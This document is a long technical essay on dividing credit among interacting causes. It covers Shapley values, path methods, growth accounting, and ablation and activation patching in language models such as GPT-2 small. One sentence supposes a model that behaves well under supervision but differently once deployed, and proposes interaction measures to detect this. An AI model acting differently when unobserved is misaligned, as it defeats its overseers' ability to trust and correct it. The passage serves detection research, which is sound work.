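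The Shapley value gives each dimension 1/2 because it uses only the corners, where the function is a pure AND: the volume is 0 if either dimension is 0. The straight-path credit also reflects that $y$ enters twice, as both width and depth. Belahcen and Mussard's construction connects the two answers. With $m$ steps per feature, it gives $x$ a credit of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{1}{6m}$, which falls from the Shapley value of 0.5 at one step to 0.417 at two and 0.35 at ten, approaching the straight-path value of $\tfrac13$.

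Every other route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also produces credits that sum to 1, but the division can be anything:

| Path | Credit to $x$ | Credit to $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, $y = x$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $y$ lags behind, $y = x^2$ | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| $x$ lags behind, $x = y^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All of $x$ first, then $y$ | 0 | 1 |
| All of $y$ first, then $x$ | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are the two possible orders of switching the causes on, and the Shapley value is their average.

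Every path method satisfies completeness, additivity and the null player axiom, so these can't be used to choose between these rows. Sundararajan and colleagues base their main argument for the straight path on symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and both start at the same value and finish at the same value, they should get equal credit. Swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change the function $xy$, but the path $y = x^2$ gives $x$ a third of the credit and $y$ two thirds. Only a path that keeps such features equal at every point can give them equal credit for every function.

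Symmetry by itself doesn't apply to features that change by different amounts. But if we also require that credit not depend on a feature's units, such as metres or feet, we can rescale any two changing features to run from 0 to 1, and symmetry then applies.

Another option is to average over several paths, as the Shapley value does. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two and gets all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each variable 1/2. They call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Reducing $x_2$ from 3 to 2 has no effect on the output, which fits the straight-path result, but setting it to 0 reduces the output to 0, which fits the Shapley value.

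The straight path is also attractive in economics because it can match what competitive markets would pay capital and labour. For the common production function $K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$, which has constant returns, a straight path from no capital and no labour credits capital with 30% of output and labour with 70%, as competitive markets would. The Shapley value would credit each with half, whatever the exponents, because neither produces anything alone.

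Growth accounting follows the path the economy took rather than a straight one, using each year's income shares as weights. The path therefore comes from the historical record, whereas for a neural network it has to come from an axiom. But Hulten explains that if an economy moves from one state to another and returns by a different route, a productivity index that started at 100 can end at some other number, even though the economy is exactly where it began.

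Hulten shows that productivity's credit doesn't depend on the path when the country has a single stable production function with constant returns, inputs earn their marginal products, and technology raises output in the same proportion whatever the mix of inputs. These conditions are demanding, since a production function for a whole country exists, roughly, only if all its plants have the same function up to a constant multiplier. Even then, the division of the remaining credit between capital and labour depends on the path unless their income shares stay constant.

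### Capital that technology called forth

The most serious dispute about growth accounts is over capital. Abramovitz gives these figures for American output per hour of work, based on estimates by Paul David for the first three periods and John Kendrick for the last:

| Period | Growth (% a year) | Credited to capital per hour (points) | Capital's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1855 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 52% |
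| 1855–1890 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 1890–1927 | 2.01 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 1929–1966 | 2.67 | 0.56 | 21% |

Taken literally, the figures mean that nineteenth-century Americans got richer mostly by accumulating capital. Productivity grew by only 0.20% a year in the first period and 0.36% in the second, the age of steam railways and mechanised farming. Subtracting the contributions of education and economies of scale from that growth leaves almost nothing to attribute to technology.

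Abramovitz doesn't believe this, because he thinks nineteenth-century technology was *capital-using*, meaning that the country could adopt it only by building far more capital per worker. By 1890, accumulated investment in railway structures and equipment exceeded that in all industry outside farming. On this account, the railways were technological progress, but most of their contribution is counted under capital.

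Abramovitz's main evidence is capital's share of income. If Americans had simply become thriftier while technology stayed the same, capital's return would have fallen as it became more abundant. Studies suggest that capital and labour are poor enough substitutes that capital's share would have fallen too. Instead, it rose by 19% in the first half of the century and another 19% in the second, so something must have been raising the demand for capital. Abramovitz claims only that this creates a presumption. The shares are reconstructed from interest rates and estimates of the capital stock.

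The percentages are also less stable than they look in the table. Over 1855–1871, which includes the Civil War, capital's share of growth is 379%, because measured productivity fell. Over 1871–1890 it is 46%. Abramovitz merges the two periods because he thinks the war postponed projects that the country carried out later, but he admits he has no solid basis for preferring the longer periods. Someone who used the shorter periods would date the change to twentieth-century growth some decades earlier.

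Abramovitz thinks that technology in the twentieth century led people to get more education in the same way. Denison credited 27% of the growth in output per worker between 1929 and 1982 to longer schooling. But keeping a child in high school cost a family about 18% of an average income in 1940 and 1960, mostly in lost earnings, and college cost about 44%. Abramovitz doubts that most families would have paid so much unless new kinds of production had made educated workers more valuable.

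This objection concerns why the machines are there in the first place, not how they interact with other causes. It treats capital as an induced cause, like the baker who comes because there is an oven. Path methods handle interaction by spreading it over the steps, but they take the growth of each cause as given. Integrated gradients likewise takes the changes in input features as given, but this is less of a problem because a program's user can set each input separately.

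Suppose output per worker is $y = A k^{0.3}$, where $k$ is capital per worker and 0.3 is capital's share. Taking logarithms gives the sum $\ln y = \ln A + 0.3 \ln k$, so $A$ and $k$ do not interact on the log scale.

Now let productivity $A$ double, while people go on investing the same fraction of output as before. Output doubles at once. Investment doubles with it, and over the years so does capital, which raises output by a further factor of $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23. The extra output pays for still more capital, and so on. Altogether output grows by a factor of

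$$2^{\,1 + 0.3 + 0.3^2 + \cdots} = 2^{1/0.7} \approx 2.69.$$

Capital per worker also ends up 2.69 times as high. In the growth equation, productivity gets credit for $\ln 2 = 0.69$ of the total log growth of $\ln 2.69 = 0.99$, or 70%, and capital gets credit for $0.3 \times 0.99 = 0.30$, or 30%. But without the gain in productivity, neither part of the growth would have happened. With the old technology, people would have had to invest twice as large a fraction of their output to maintain that much capital.

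### Moving the credit back to productivity

In 1975, Charles Hulten proposed a correction that transfers credit from capital to productivity for the capital growth that productivity growth induced. American output grew by 4.15% a year between 1948 and 1966. The usual productivity residual was 1.42 points, or 34% of that growth. Hulten's *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* gives a corrected figure of 2.67 points, or 64%.

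The same reasoning applies to materials that one industry makes for another. Suppose a mill sells all its flour, worth 50, to bakeries, which use it and their own labour to make bread worth 100. If the mill and the bakeries each become 1% more efficient, the 1% increase in flour raises bread output by 0.5% and the bakeries' own improvement adds 1%, so final output rises by 1.5%. Hulten shows that the right weight for each industry is its total sales divided by the economy's final output, here 0.5 for the mill and 1 for the bakeries. The weights add up to more than 1 because an improvement in one industry also provides more material for the next.

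Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (1997), in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, handle induced capital by rewriting the production function. They replace capital per worker with capital per unit of output. Without their additional term for education, and in the notation used here, the result is

$$\frac{Y}{L} = A^{1/(1-\alpha)} \left(\frac{K}{Y}\right)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $Y$ is output and $\alpha$ is capital's share. In the example above, capital and output both rose 2.69 times, so $K/Y$ didn't change and productivity gets all the credit. If people had doubled the fraction of output they invest, with no change in technology, $K/Y$ would have doubled in the long run. Output per worker would have risen by 35%, and capital would have got all the credit. The usual growth equation gives the same answer in that second case, so the two methods differ only over capital that productivity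 brought about.

With this equation, Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare attribute half or more of the differences in output per worker among 98 countries in 1985 to productivity. An influential earlier study by Mankiw, Romer and Weil had attributed 78% of them to physical capital and education. The earlier study used the same rearranged equation, so the reversal is not evidence about induced capital. The result changed mainly because education was measured differently. Counting all levels of schooling instead of only secondary school was enough to lower the 78% to 40%.

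The choice of equation matters more for the debate about East Asia. Several studies had found that Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew mainly by adding capital and labour. Paul Krugman concluded that their growth would have to slow, since each additional machine adds less than the one before. Hulten reports that productivity accounts for about a third of growth in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan on the usual measure, but nearly half when the capital–output ratio is held constant.

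Neither correction is reliable if productivity itself has causes. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare raise two such possibilities. Weak property rights may discourage both investment and the adoption of new technology, so the two would move together without either causing the other. More schooling may also help a country adopt technology, and then the rearranged equation would credit productivity with an effect of education.

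Aghion and Howitt (2017), in *Some Thoughts on Capital Accumulation, Innovation, and Growth*, build a model in which capital and innovation influence each other. Innovation makes capital more productive, so people invest more. More capital increases the profits of a successful innovator, so firms innovate more. Both are essential to long-run growth in the model. Abramovitz also describes how capital influences technology. New methods often come built into new machines, and people discover further improvements by using them. In an economy like this, giving productivity all the credit for induced capital would repeat the original mistake in the opposite direction.

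Defenders of the usual growth accounts can reply that these describe only *proximate* sources of growth, the immediate changes in inputs and productivity, and leave their causes to other research. In Hulten's similar view, the residual correctly measures how far the production function has shifted, while the growth that the shift led to is a separate quantity. In the worked example, capital's 30% is exactly the part of the growth (in logarithms) that would be missing if a law had frozen capital at its old level, but it is a poor guide to what would have happened if nobody had invented the new technology.

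Abramovitz doesn't think that calling the items in a growth account "proximate" resolves the problem. He accepts, as everyone does, that deeper causes lie behind them, but he objects that the items affect one another, while adding up their contributions treats them as independent. He would keep the accounts as a starting point and use historical evidence, such as the movement of capital's share of income, to work out how much of the investment would have happened anyway.

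## Measuring what is lost when a part is removed

Many researchers would credit the bakery's oven with its removal effect of 90. They don't divide the 70 that the oven and baker produce together, so they give up completeness.

In return they get a number that someone can act on. The owner needs the figure of 90 to decide how much to spend on insurance or repairs, and can check it by switching off the oven for a day. The owner can't check the oven's Shapley value of 55 this way, because no single change to the bakery raises or lowers takings by 55. Designers of teams of learning agents use the same idea when they reward each agent for the difference its presence makes to the team's result.

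Removal is especially easy to test in a neural network because a researcher can rerun the network on the same input with one part altered, whereas economists can't rerun the nineteenth century without railways. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this ability to having a time machine.

### Ablating one part

Researchers often demonstrate the method on GPT-2 small, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The network gives every possible next word a score, called a *logit*, and it should score "Mary" above "John". It contains 144 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and many simpler units called neurons. Each part passes on its *activation*, a number or list of numbers, for later parts to use. To ablate one head, a researcher

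1. runs the network on the prompt and records how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John";
2. runs it again on the same prompt, but overwrites the head's activation with some other value and lets all later parts respond;
3. subtracts the new margin from the old one, and averages the result over many prompts.

If the margin falls from 3 to 2, the head's removal effect is 1. This includes any effect the head has through later parts, minus the amount by which those parts make up for the loss.

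An oven can be taken out and its space left empty, but an attention head's output has to be replaced with some value, because later parts of the network always take an input there. Researchers disagree about which value to use.

*Zero ablation* replaces the head's activation with zeros. It is simple, and it shows what would happen if someone deleted the head to make the network smaller. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, which need not be neutral for the network. Suppose a head's activation is always 7, 8 or 9, depending on the prompt, with an average of 8. Zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it. *Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average, so it removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. This makes it better for finding out what information the head carries about a particular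 prompt.

But an average can itself be a value that never occurs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, which no input produces. *Resample ablation* avoids this by using the activation from another input, chosen at random.

If a head's activation is replaced with one from a prompt about Alice while the rest of the network is processing a prompt about Mary, the output may get worse because the network has received contradictory information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this *spoofing* and distinguish it from *deletion*, the loss of the information the head used to carry. Their *optimal ablation* replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. No replacement that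 ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does as much damage as the constants it draws from do on average.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the usual methods measure. Their replacement constant is tuned to the task, though, so it can preserve anything the component contributes equally on every prompt. Someone planning to delete the component would want to know about that contribution.

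Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on a single scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it. The halfway value, 4, favours neither version. If 6 counts as a dose of +1, 4 as 0 and 2 as −1, then a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{v - 4}{2}.$$

Zero ablation has a dose of −2, so it pushes the neuron's activation well past its value on the false statement. If the neuron's average over the data is 5, mean ablation has a dose of +0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. Two researchers using these methods could both report removing the neuron, even though they changed its activation by very different amounts.

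Some broad findings hold across ablation methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on a model with 32 billion parameters. With all three, ablating neurons associated with a subject area reduced accuracy in that area more than ablating neurons associated with other areas did. Rankings of individual parts depend more on the method. Li and Janson compared rankings from different ablation methods with one based on activations from carefully matched prompts. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

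### Copying activations between two prompts

*Activation patching* uses matched prompts of this kind. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher can pair that prompt with "The Louvre is in", save a part's activation from one run and paste it into the other. The choice of the second prompt determines which parts the method locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that pairing the English prompt with its Italian translation would locate the parts that track language, but the parts that recall the city might show no difference.

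The researcher can copy activations in either direction. *Noising* starts from the intact run on the Colosseum prompt and pastes in one activation from the Louvre run, to see whether "Rome" becomes less likely. *Denoising* starts from the Louvre run, called the corrupted run, and pastes in one activation from the Colosseum run, to see whether "Rome" becomes more likely. If we treat the corrupted run as the baseline, noising measures a removal effect and denoising measures a solo effect.

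The bakery tables from the first section show how much the direction matters. A and B are the two causes in each table, and in the last column A is the oven and B is the baker.

| Change in the output | Pure AND | Two ovens (OR) | Oven and baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Noising B | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Denoising A | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Noising finds both parts of an AND and neither part of an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

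A part's solo effect in a network can depend on other parts, because a pasted activation already reflects the earlier computation in the run it came from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer, even though the neuron needs the head to produce it.

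*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of several models in both directions. For GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.51 on the Mary-and-John task with all the names replaced by unrelated ones, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The difference between a head's two scores is its interaction with the rest of the network, and this interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly alike.

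### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers argued about removal long before computer scientists did. In 1748 David Hume wrote that when one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". David Lewis developed this idea into a theory in 1973. Lawyers apply a similar *but-for test* when they ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act.

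Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it, which makes this a case of *overdetermination*. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so neither rock counts as a cause under the but-for test.

In a case of *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The but-for test again identifies no cause, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's hadn't. Here that result seems plainly wrong, because nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

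Both stories have the same table as the two ovens, because the bottle stays whole if no rocks are thrown and breaks if one or two are. Any rule that uses only the table has to treat the two stories alike. The Shapley value would give Suzy and Billy half the credit each in both, including the one where Billy missed.

One way to tell them apart is to hold some actual facts fixed during the test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the example of Alice, whom a lender rejects because she is a woman, without checking her credit. Her credit is bad, so if she had been a man, the lender would have run the check and rejected her anyway. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was a cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, removing Suzy's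 rock saves it. This doesn't help when both rocks hit together, because Billy's rock did touch the bottle, so only the pair of rocks passes the test.

A researcher can apply the same procedure to a network by ablating a part while freezing its suspected backups at their activations from the intact run. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this to GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, performance fell sharply, which it had not done when the backups could respond.

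No version of the test handles every case. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a widespread consensus that no definition of cause can fit all the cases philosophers have devised, even though people intuitively agree about many of those cases.

### Why these cases may mislead interpretability

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted Lewis's theory without allowing for its known problems. Two rocks rarely hit a bottle at once, but many neurons in a network layer act at the same time, and some are likely to do similar work. Researchers can often delete much of a network without hurting its performance much, which suggests redundancy is common. If two neurons both push a third towards its maximum, ablating only one of them changes little, so a search that tests parts one at a time could miss both.

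Mueller treats backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones, as a case of preemption. (Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that many apparent backups oppose the main part all along, and that ablation merely releases this opposition.) Mueller writes that ablation would find the main part and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup were perfect, removing the main part would have no effect, so ablation would miss the main part too.

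Mueller argues that the parts ablation misses may not be random. If a network stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will keep overlooking those kinds and give a biased picture of the network, even if it misses only a few parts out of millions.

Dependence also doesn't always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a part of a network can have a large effect on an intermediate step but little removal effect on the output. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier analysis had identified a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing that led to the feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself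 instead of on the output, and found a chain of earlier features. Some detected single numbers, others lists of numbers, and others increasing sequences.

The evidence for true overdetermination is the weakest point in the case. Mueller admits that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several parts of a network push the same way, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a visible effect. Backups also tend to compensate only partly for a removed part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a study in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would leave 30% visible. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only the parts whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can still discard a part whose effect has been weakened.

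### What defenders of removal can do

Mueller still considers counterfactual tests the most practical ones available for networks. Removing parts in groups would address redundancy, but there are usually too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ groups of all sizes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset, but only within groups of neurons that a researcher has already picked out.

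Gong and colleagues have a method for finding backups that takes less computation. They start with a known set of main parts and measure every other part's removal effect with that set in place, then again with the set removed. The second oven's removal effect is 0 while the first is working and 100 once the first is gone, which identifies it as a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single parts in the intact network can't always identify backups, because a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part. In GPT-2 small, their method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backup heads, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while the best method without removal scored 0.67. However, the researcher has to know the main parts already, and when two parts share the work equally and each hides the other's removal effect, there may be no known part to start from.

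Another remedy is to run both noising and denoising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of what this adds. Two parts, A and B, both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Researchers often test a proposed *circuit*, a set of parts that carries out a task, by ablating everything outside it. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test, so a preference for small circuits would rule out the correct answer, which includes both. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 shows that B is not the whole circuit, because the real network's output changes from 0 to 1.

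Chen and colleagues use both noising and denoising to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. As a check, they removed one or two connections from each gate. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, very little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps far more than denoising, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND, so they keep roughly equal numbers from each search.

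Removing parts one at a time and adding them one at a time can both fail to detect any of the parts that matter. Suppose a network outputs 100 if at least two of its three parts are present and 0 otherwise. Removing one part from the intact network changes nothing because the other two are enough, and adding one part to the baseline changes nothing because one isn't enough. Each part's removal effect and solo effect are therefore 0, although its Shapley value is about 33. Detecting these parts requires a test that changes two of them at once.

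Defenders can also accept that credits don't need to add up. Each removal effect correctly measures what is lost when one part is removed alone, and these losses can overlap. It would be a mistake to predict the loss from removing several parts by adding their separate effects. Removing both the oven and the baker causes a loss of 100, not the 170 given by the sum, and removing both ovens causes a loss of 100, not 0.

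Removing more of a real network can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, the margin between the two names fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is working but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

### Estimating removal effects from gradients

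Testing parts one at a time is already expensive in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, and each would need its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation. If a part's activation is $a$ in the intact run and $a'$ in the corrupted run, its estimated effect on the output $f$ is

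$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken at the intact run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, recommends the method for generating hypotheses that researchers then test more rigorously.

Like the simple gradient method for input features, this estimate can badly misjudge even a single part if the gradient changes between $a$ and $a'$. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe an attention head in GPT-2 small that ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and correct it by also calculating how the gradient changes as the activation changes.

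Interactions between parts are a separate problem, which remains even when the estimate for each part is exact. Suppose removing a part changes its value from 1 to 0. In an AND, $f = ab$, the estimated loss is correctly 1 for each part, but these estimates add up to 2, while removing both parts lowers $f$ by only 1. In an OR, $f = a + b - ab$, both gradients are 0 in the intact run, so the estimated loss is 0 for each part. This is correct for removing either part alone, but removing both lowers $f$ by 1.

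A search that removes parts one after another would find one of the two parts of the OR, because B becomes essential once A is gone. The order of the search determines which one it finds. The gradient method measures everything on the intact run and, as Chen and colleagues point out, finds neither. Zhang and Wang's correction treats each part separately and omits the terms linking parts, since those would need a calculation for every pair.

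## Reporting the interaction instead of dividing it

A bookkeeper could list the bakery's 70 separately: 20 for the oven, 10 for the baker and 70 for having both. The account adds up to 100, and nobody has to divide the 70. People who prefer this account see the interaction as a finding about how the bakery works, and think dividing it loses that finding.

The Shapley values of 55 and 45 don't show how much the owner would lose by removing either cause. Two unrelated businesses that earn 55 and 45 have the same Shapley values, but closing one of them costs 55 or 45, while breaking the oven costs 90. The owner can reconstruct the whole table of takings, including every solo and removal effect, from the figures 20, 10 and 70.

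Dividing an interaction can hide an effect completely. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris mention the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), each input alone raises the output to 1, but both together leave it at 0. The full account is 1 for each input and −2 for their interaction. Splitting the −2 equally gives each input a Shapley value of 0, the same as an input that does nothing.

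MacLeod and colleagues point out that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming they are zero. They also suggest that measuring interactions could be useful in AI safety. If a model behaved well under supervision and its attributions look slightly different once it is in use, a new interaction between its parts would suggest that it is now doing something different in kind.

### An entry for every group

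With more than two causes, a complete account needs an entry for every group of them, namely its Harsanyi dividend. If the baseline has a value of 0,

$$\Delta(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} \Delta(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Suppose the bakery's owner buys a van, which earns 15 by carrying other people's goods. Without a baker, the van and the oven earn no more together than they do separately. The van lets the baker sell sandwiches at the railway station, which brings in an extra 15. With the oven, the baker and the van, the bakery can also deliver bread, and total takings reach 160.

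| Group | Takings | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Oven | 20 | 20 |
| Baker | 10 | 10 |
| Van | 15 | 15 |
| Oven and baker | 100 | 70 |
| Oven and van | 35 | 0 |
| Baker and van | 40 | 15 |
| All three | 160 | 30 |

The last dividend is 160 − (20 + 10 + 15 + 70 + 0 + 15) = 30. The dividends inside any group add up to its takings, so the list contains the same information as the table of takings.

Sharing each group's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley values. The oven gets 20 + 70/2 + 0/2 + 30/3 = 65, the baker gets 62.5 and the van gets 32.5. Adding up the full dividends of every group that includes the oven gives its removal effect, which is 20 + 70 + 0 + 30 = 120.

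### Why pairs have no single right answer

Reporting every interaction among twenty causes would take more than a million entries, so most people who report interactions stop at pairs. In the example with three causes, they would then have to decide what to do with the 30 that belongs to all three.

If only single causes can get credit, the axioms behind the Shapley value settle the matter. Symmetry makes the three shares equal, and completeness makes each of them 10. If pairs can also get credit, symmetry requires only that each cause get the same amount $s$ and each pair the same amount $p$. Completeness adds that

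$$3s + 3p = 30.$$

This has infinitely many solutions, including $s = 10$ and $p = 0$, $s = 0$ and $p = 10$, and $s = -5$ and $p = 15$. The axioms don't even settle the account for the original bakery, since giving the oven and baker 35 each and the pair nothing also satisfies them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare several ways of choosing. Three of them give these figures for the bakery with a van:

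| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| Baker | 62.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Van | 32.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Oven and baker | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Oven and van | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Baker and van | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 160 | 160 |

The *Shapley interaction index* averages a group's interaction over the situations in which it could occur. The oven and baker have an interaction of 70 without the van and 100 with it, which averages to 85. In general,

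$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\; \Delta_S v(T),$$

where $\Delta_S v(T)$ is the interaction within $S$ when the causes in $T$ are already switched on. For a single cause, this is the ordinary Shapley value. The single causes therefore use up the whole 160, and the pairs come on top. Even for the original bakery, the index lists 55, 45 and 70, which add up to 170. It gives up completeness, but each pair's figure has a clear meaning and stays the same however many groups the report includes.

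The *Shapley–Taylor index* restores completeness by leaving single causes with their solo effects and pushing everything from larger groups onto the pairs. *Faith-Shap* instead chooses the figures that best predict the takings of every group. With credits $E_T$ for groups of up to $\ell$ causes, it minimises

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le \ell} E_T\Bigr)^2.$$

The weights $\mu(S)$ are those that produce the Shapley value when $\ell = 1$. The fit must be exact for the full group, which guarantees completeness. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index based on this kind of fit satisfies all four axioms when they are extended to groups. The Shapley–Taylor index also satisfies them but isn't such a fit, so Tsai and colleagues' index is unique only if we accept prediction as the goal.

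In the example, Faith-Shap predicts 15 + 5 + 85 = 105 for the oven and baker, but the actual figure is 100. Its predictions are off by 5 for every group except the full set of three. The Shapley–Taylor index is exact for single causes but off by 10 for every pair.

Although the fit is better, the oven's 15 doesn't correspond to anything the owner could observe. The oven's number also depends on the largest group of causes in the list: it is 65 if the list includes only single causes, 15 if it also includes pairs, and 20 if it also includes all three together. Tsai and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a short explanation and a long one need different numbers. However, anyone who reads the 15 as the effect of the oven alone will be wrong.

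The example in Faith-Shap makes a good case for prediction. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair on the team loses 0.2 units through friction. All eleven together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and one person alone also produces 0. The Shapley–Taylor index therefore gives 0 to every person and every pair, although a team of five would produce 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the example's actual values of 1 and −0.2.

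Averaging over situations can also make positive and negative interactions cancel. The previous section described a network that outputs 100 if at least two of its three parts are present. Its dividends are 0 for each part, 100 for each pair and −200 for all three. Any two parts are complements when the third is absent and substitutes when it is present. Both the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give every pair 0, so someone who saw only the pair values would conclude that the parts don't interact.

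### What noising measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues have a theory of the interaction that activation patching detects between parts of a neural network. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each attention head adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later parts read. When a researcher replaces one head's activation, the later parts still receive everything that goes around that head. This *bypass* includes the earlier contents of the stream and the output of the other heads in the same layer.

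Let $a$ be the intact prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the head. Combining the two prompts gives four possible runs:

| Bypass from | Head from | Output | Bakery equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact prompt | Intact prompt | $Y(a)$ | Oven and baker: 100 |
| Corrupted prompt | Intact prompt | $Y(a', M(a))$ | Oven only: 20 |
| Intact prompt | Corrupted prompt | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | Baker only: 10 |
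| Corrupted prompt | Corrupted prompt | $Y(a')$ | Neither: 0 |

Denoising compares the second run with the fourth, and measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the *pure indirect effect*: the effect that passes through the head while its bypass stays at the baseline. Noising compares the first run with the third. Its result is the pure indirect effect plus an interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

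In the bakery, INT = 100 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 70, so noising the oven gives 90 = 20 + 70. The formula comes from epidemiology, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* has the same four terms for an exposure and a mediator. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising result the *natural indirect effect*, but Judea Pearl originally used that name for what they call the pure indirect effect. The oven's natural indirect effect could therefore be 90 in one paper and 20 in another.

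The size of the interaction depends on how the later layers respond. Let $z'$ be the residual stream in the corrupted run, just after the head has added its output. Between the two prompts, the head's output changes by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. If the later layers compute a function $\Psi$ of the stream, then

$$\text{INT} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) + \Psi(z').$$

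Suppose $\Psi$ is *affine*, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum, $\Psi(z) = c + w \cdot z$. Then the head's change adds $w \cdot \delta_M$ to the output whatever the state of the bypass, so noising and denoising give the same result and the interaction is zero.

An interaction can arise only if the output's response to the head changes as the bypass changes. Second derivatives measure this, so for a smooth function

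$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|.$$

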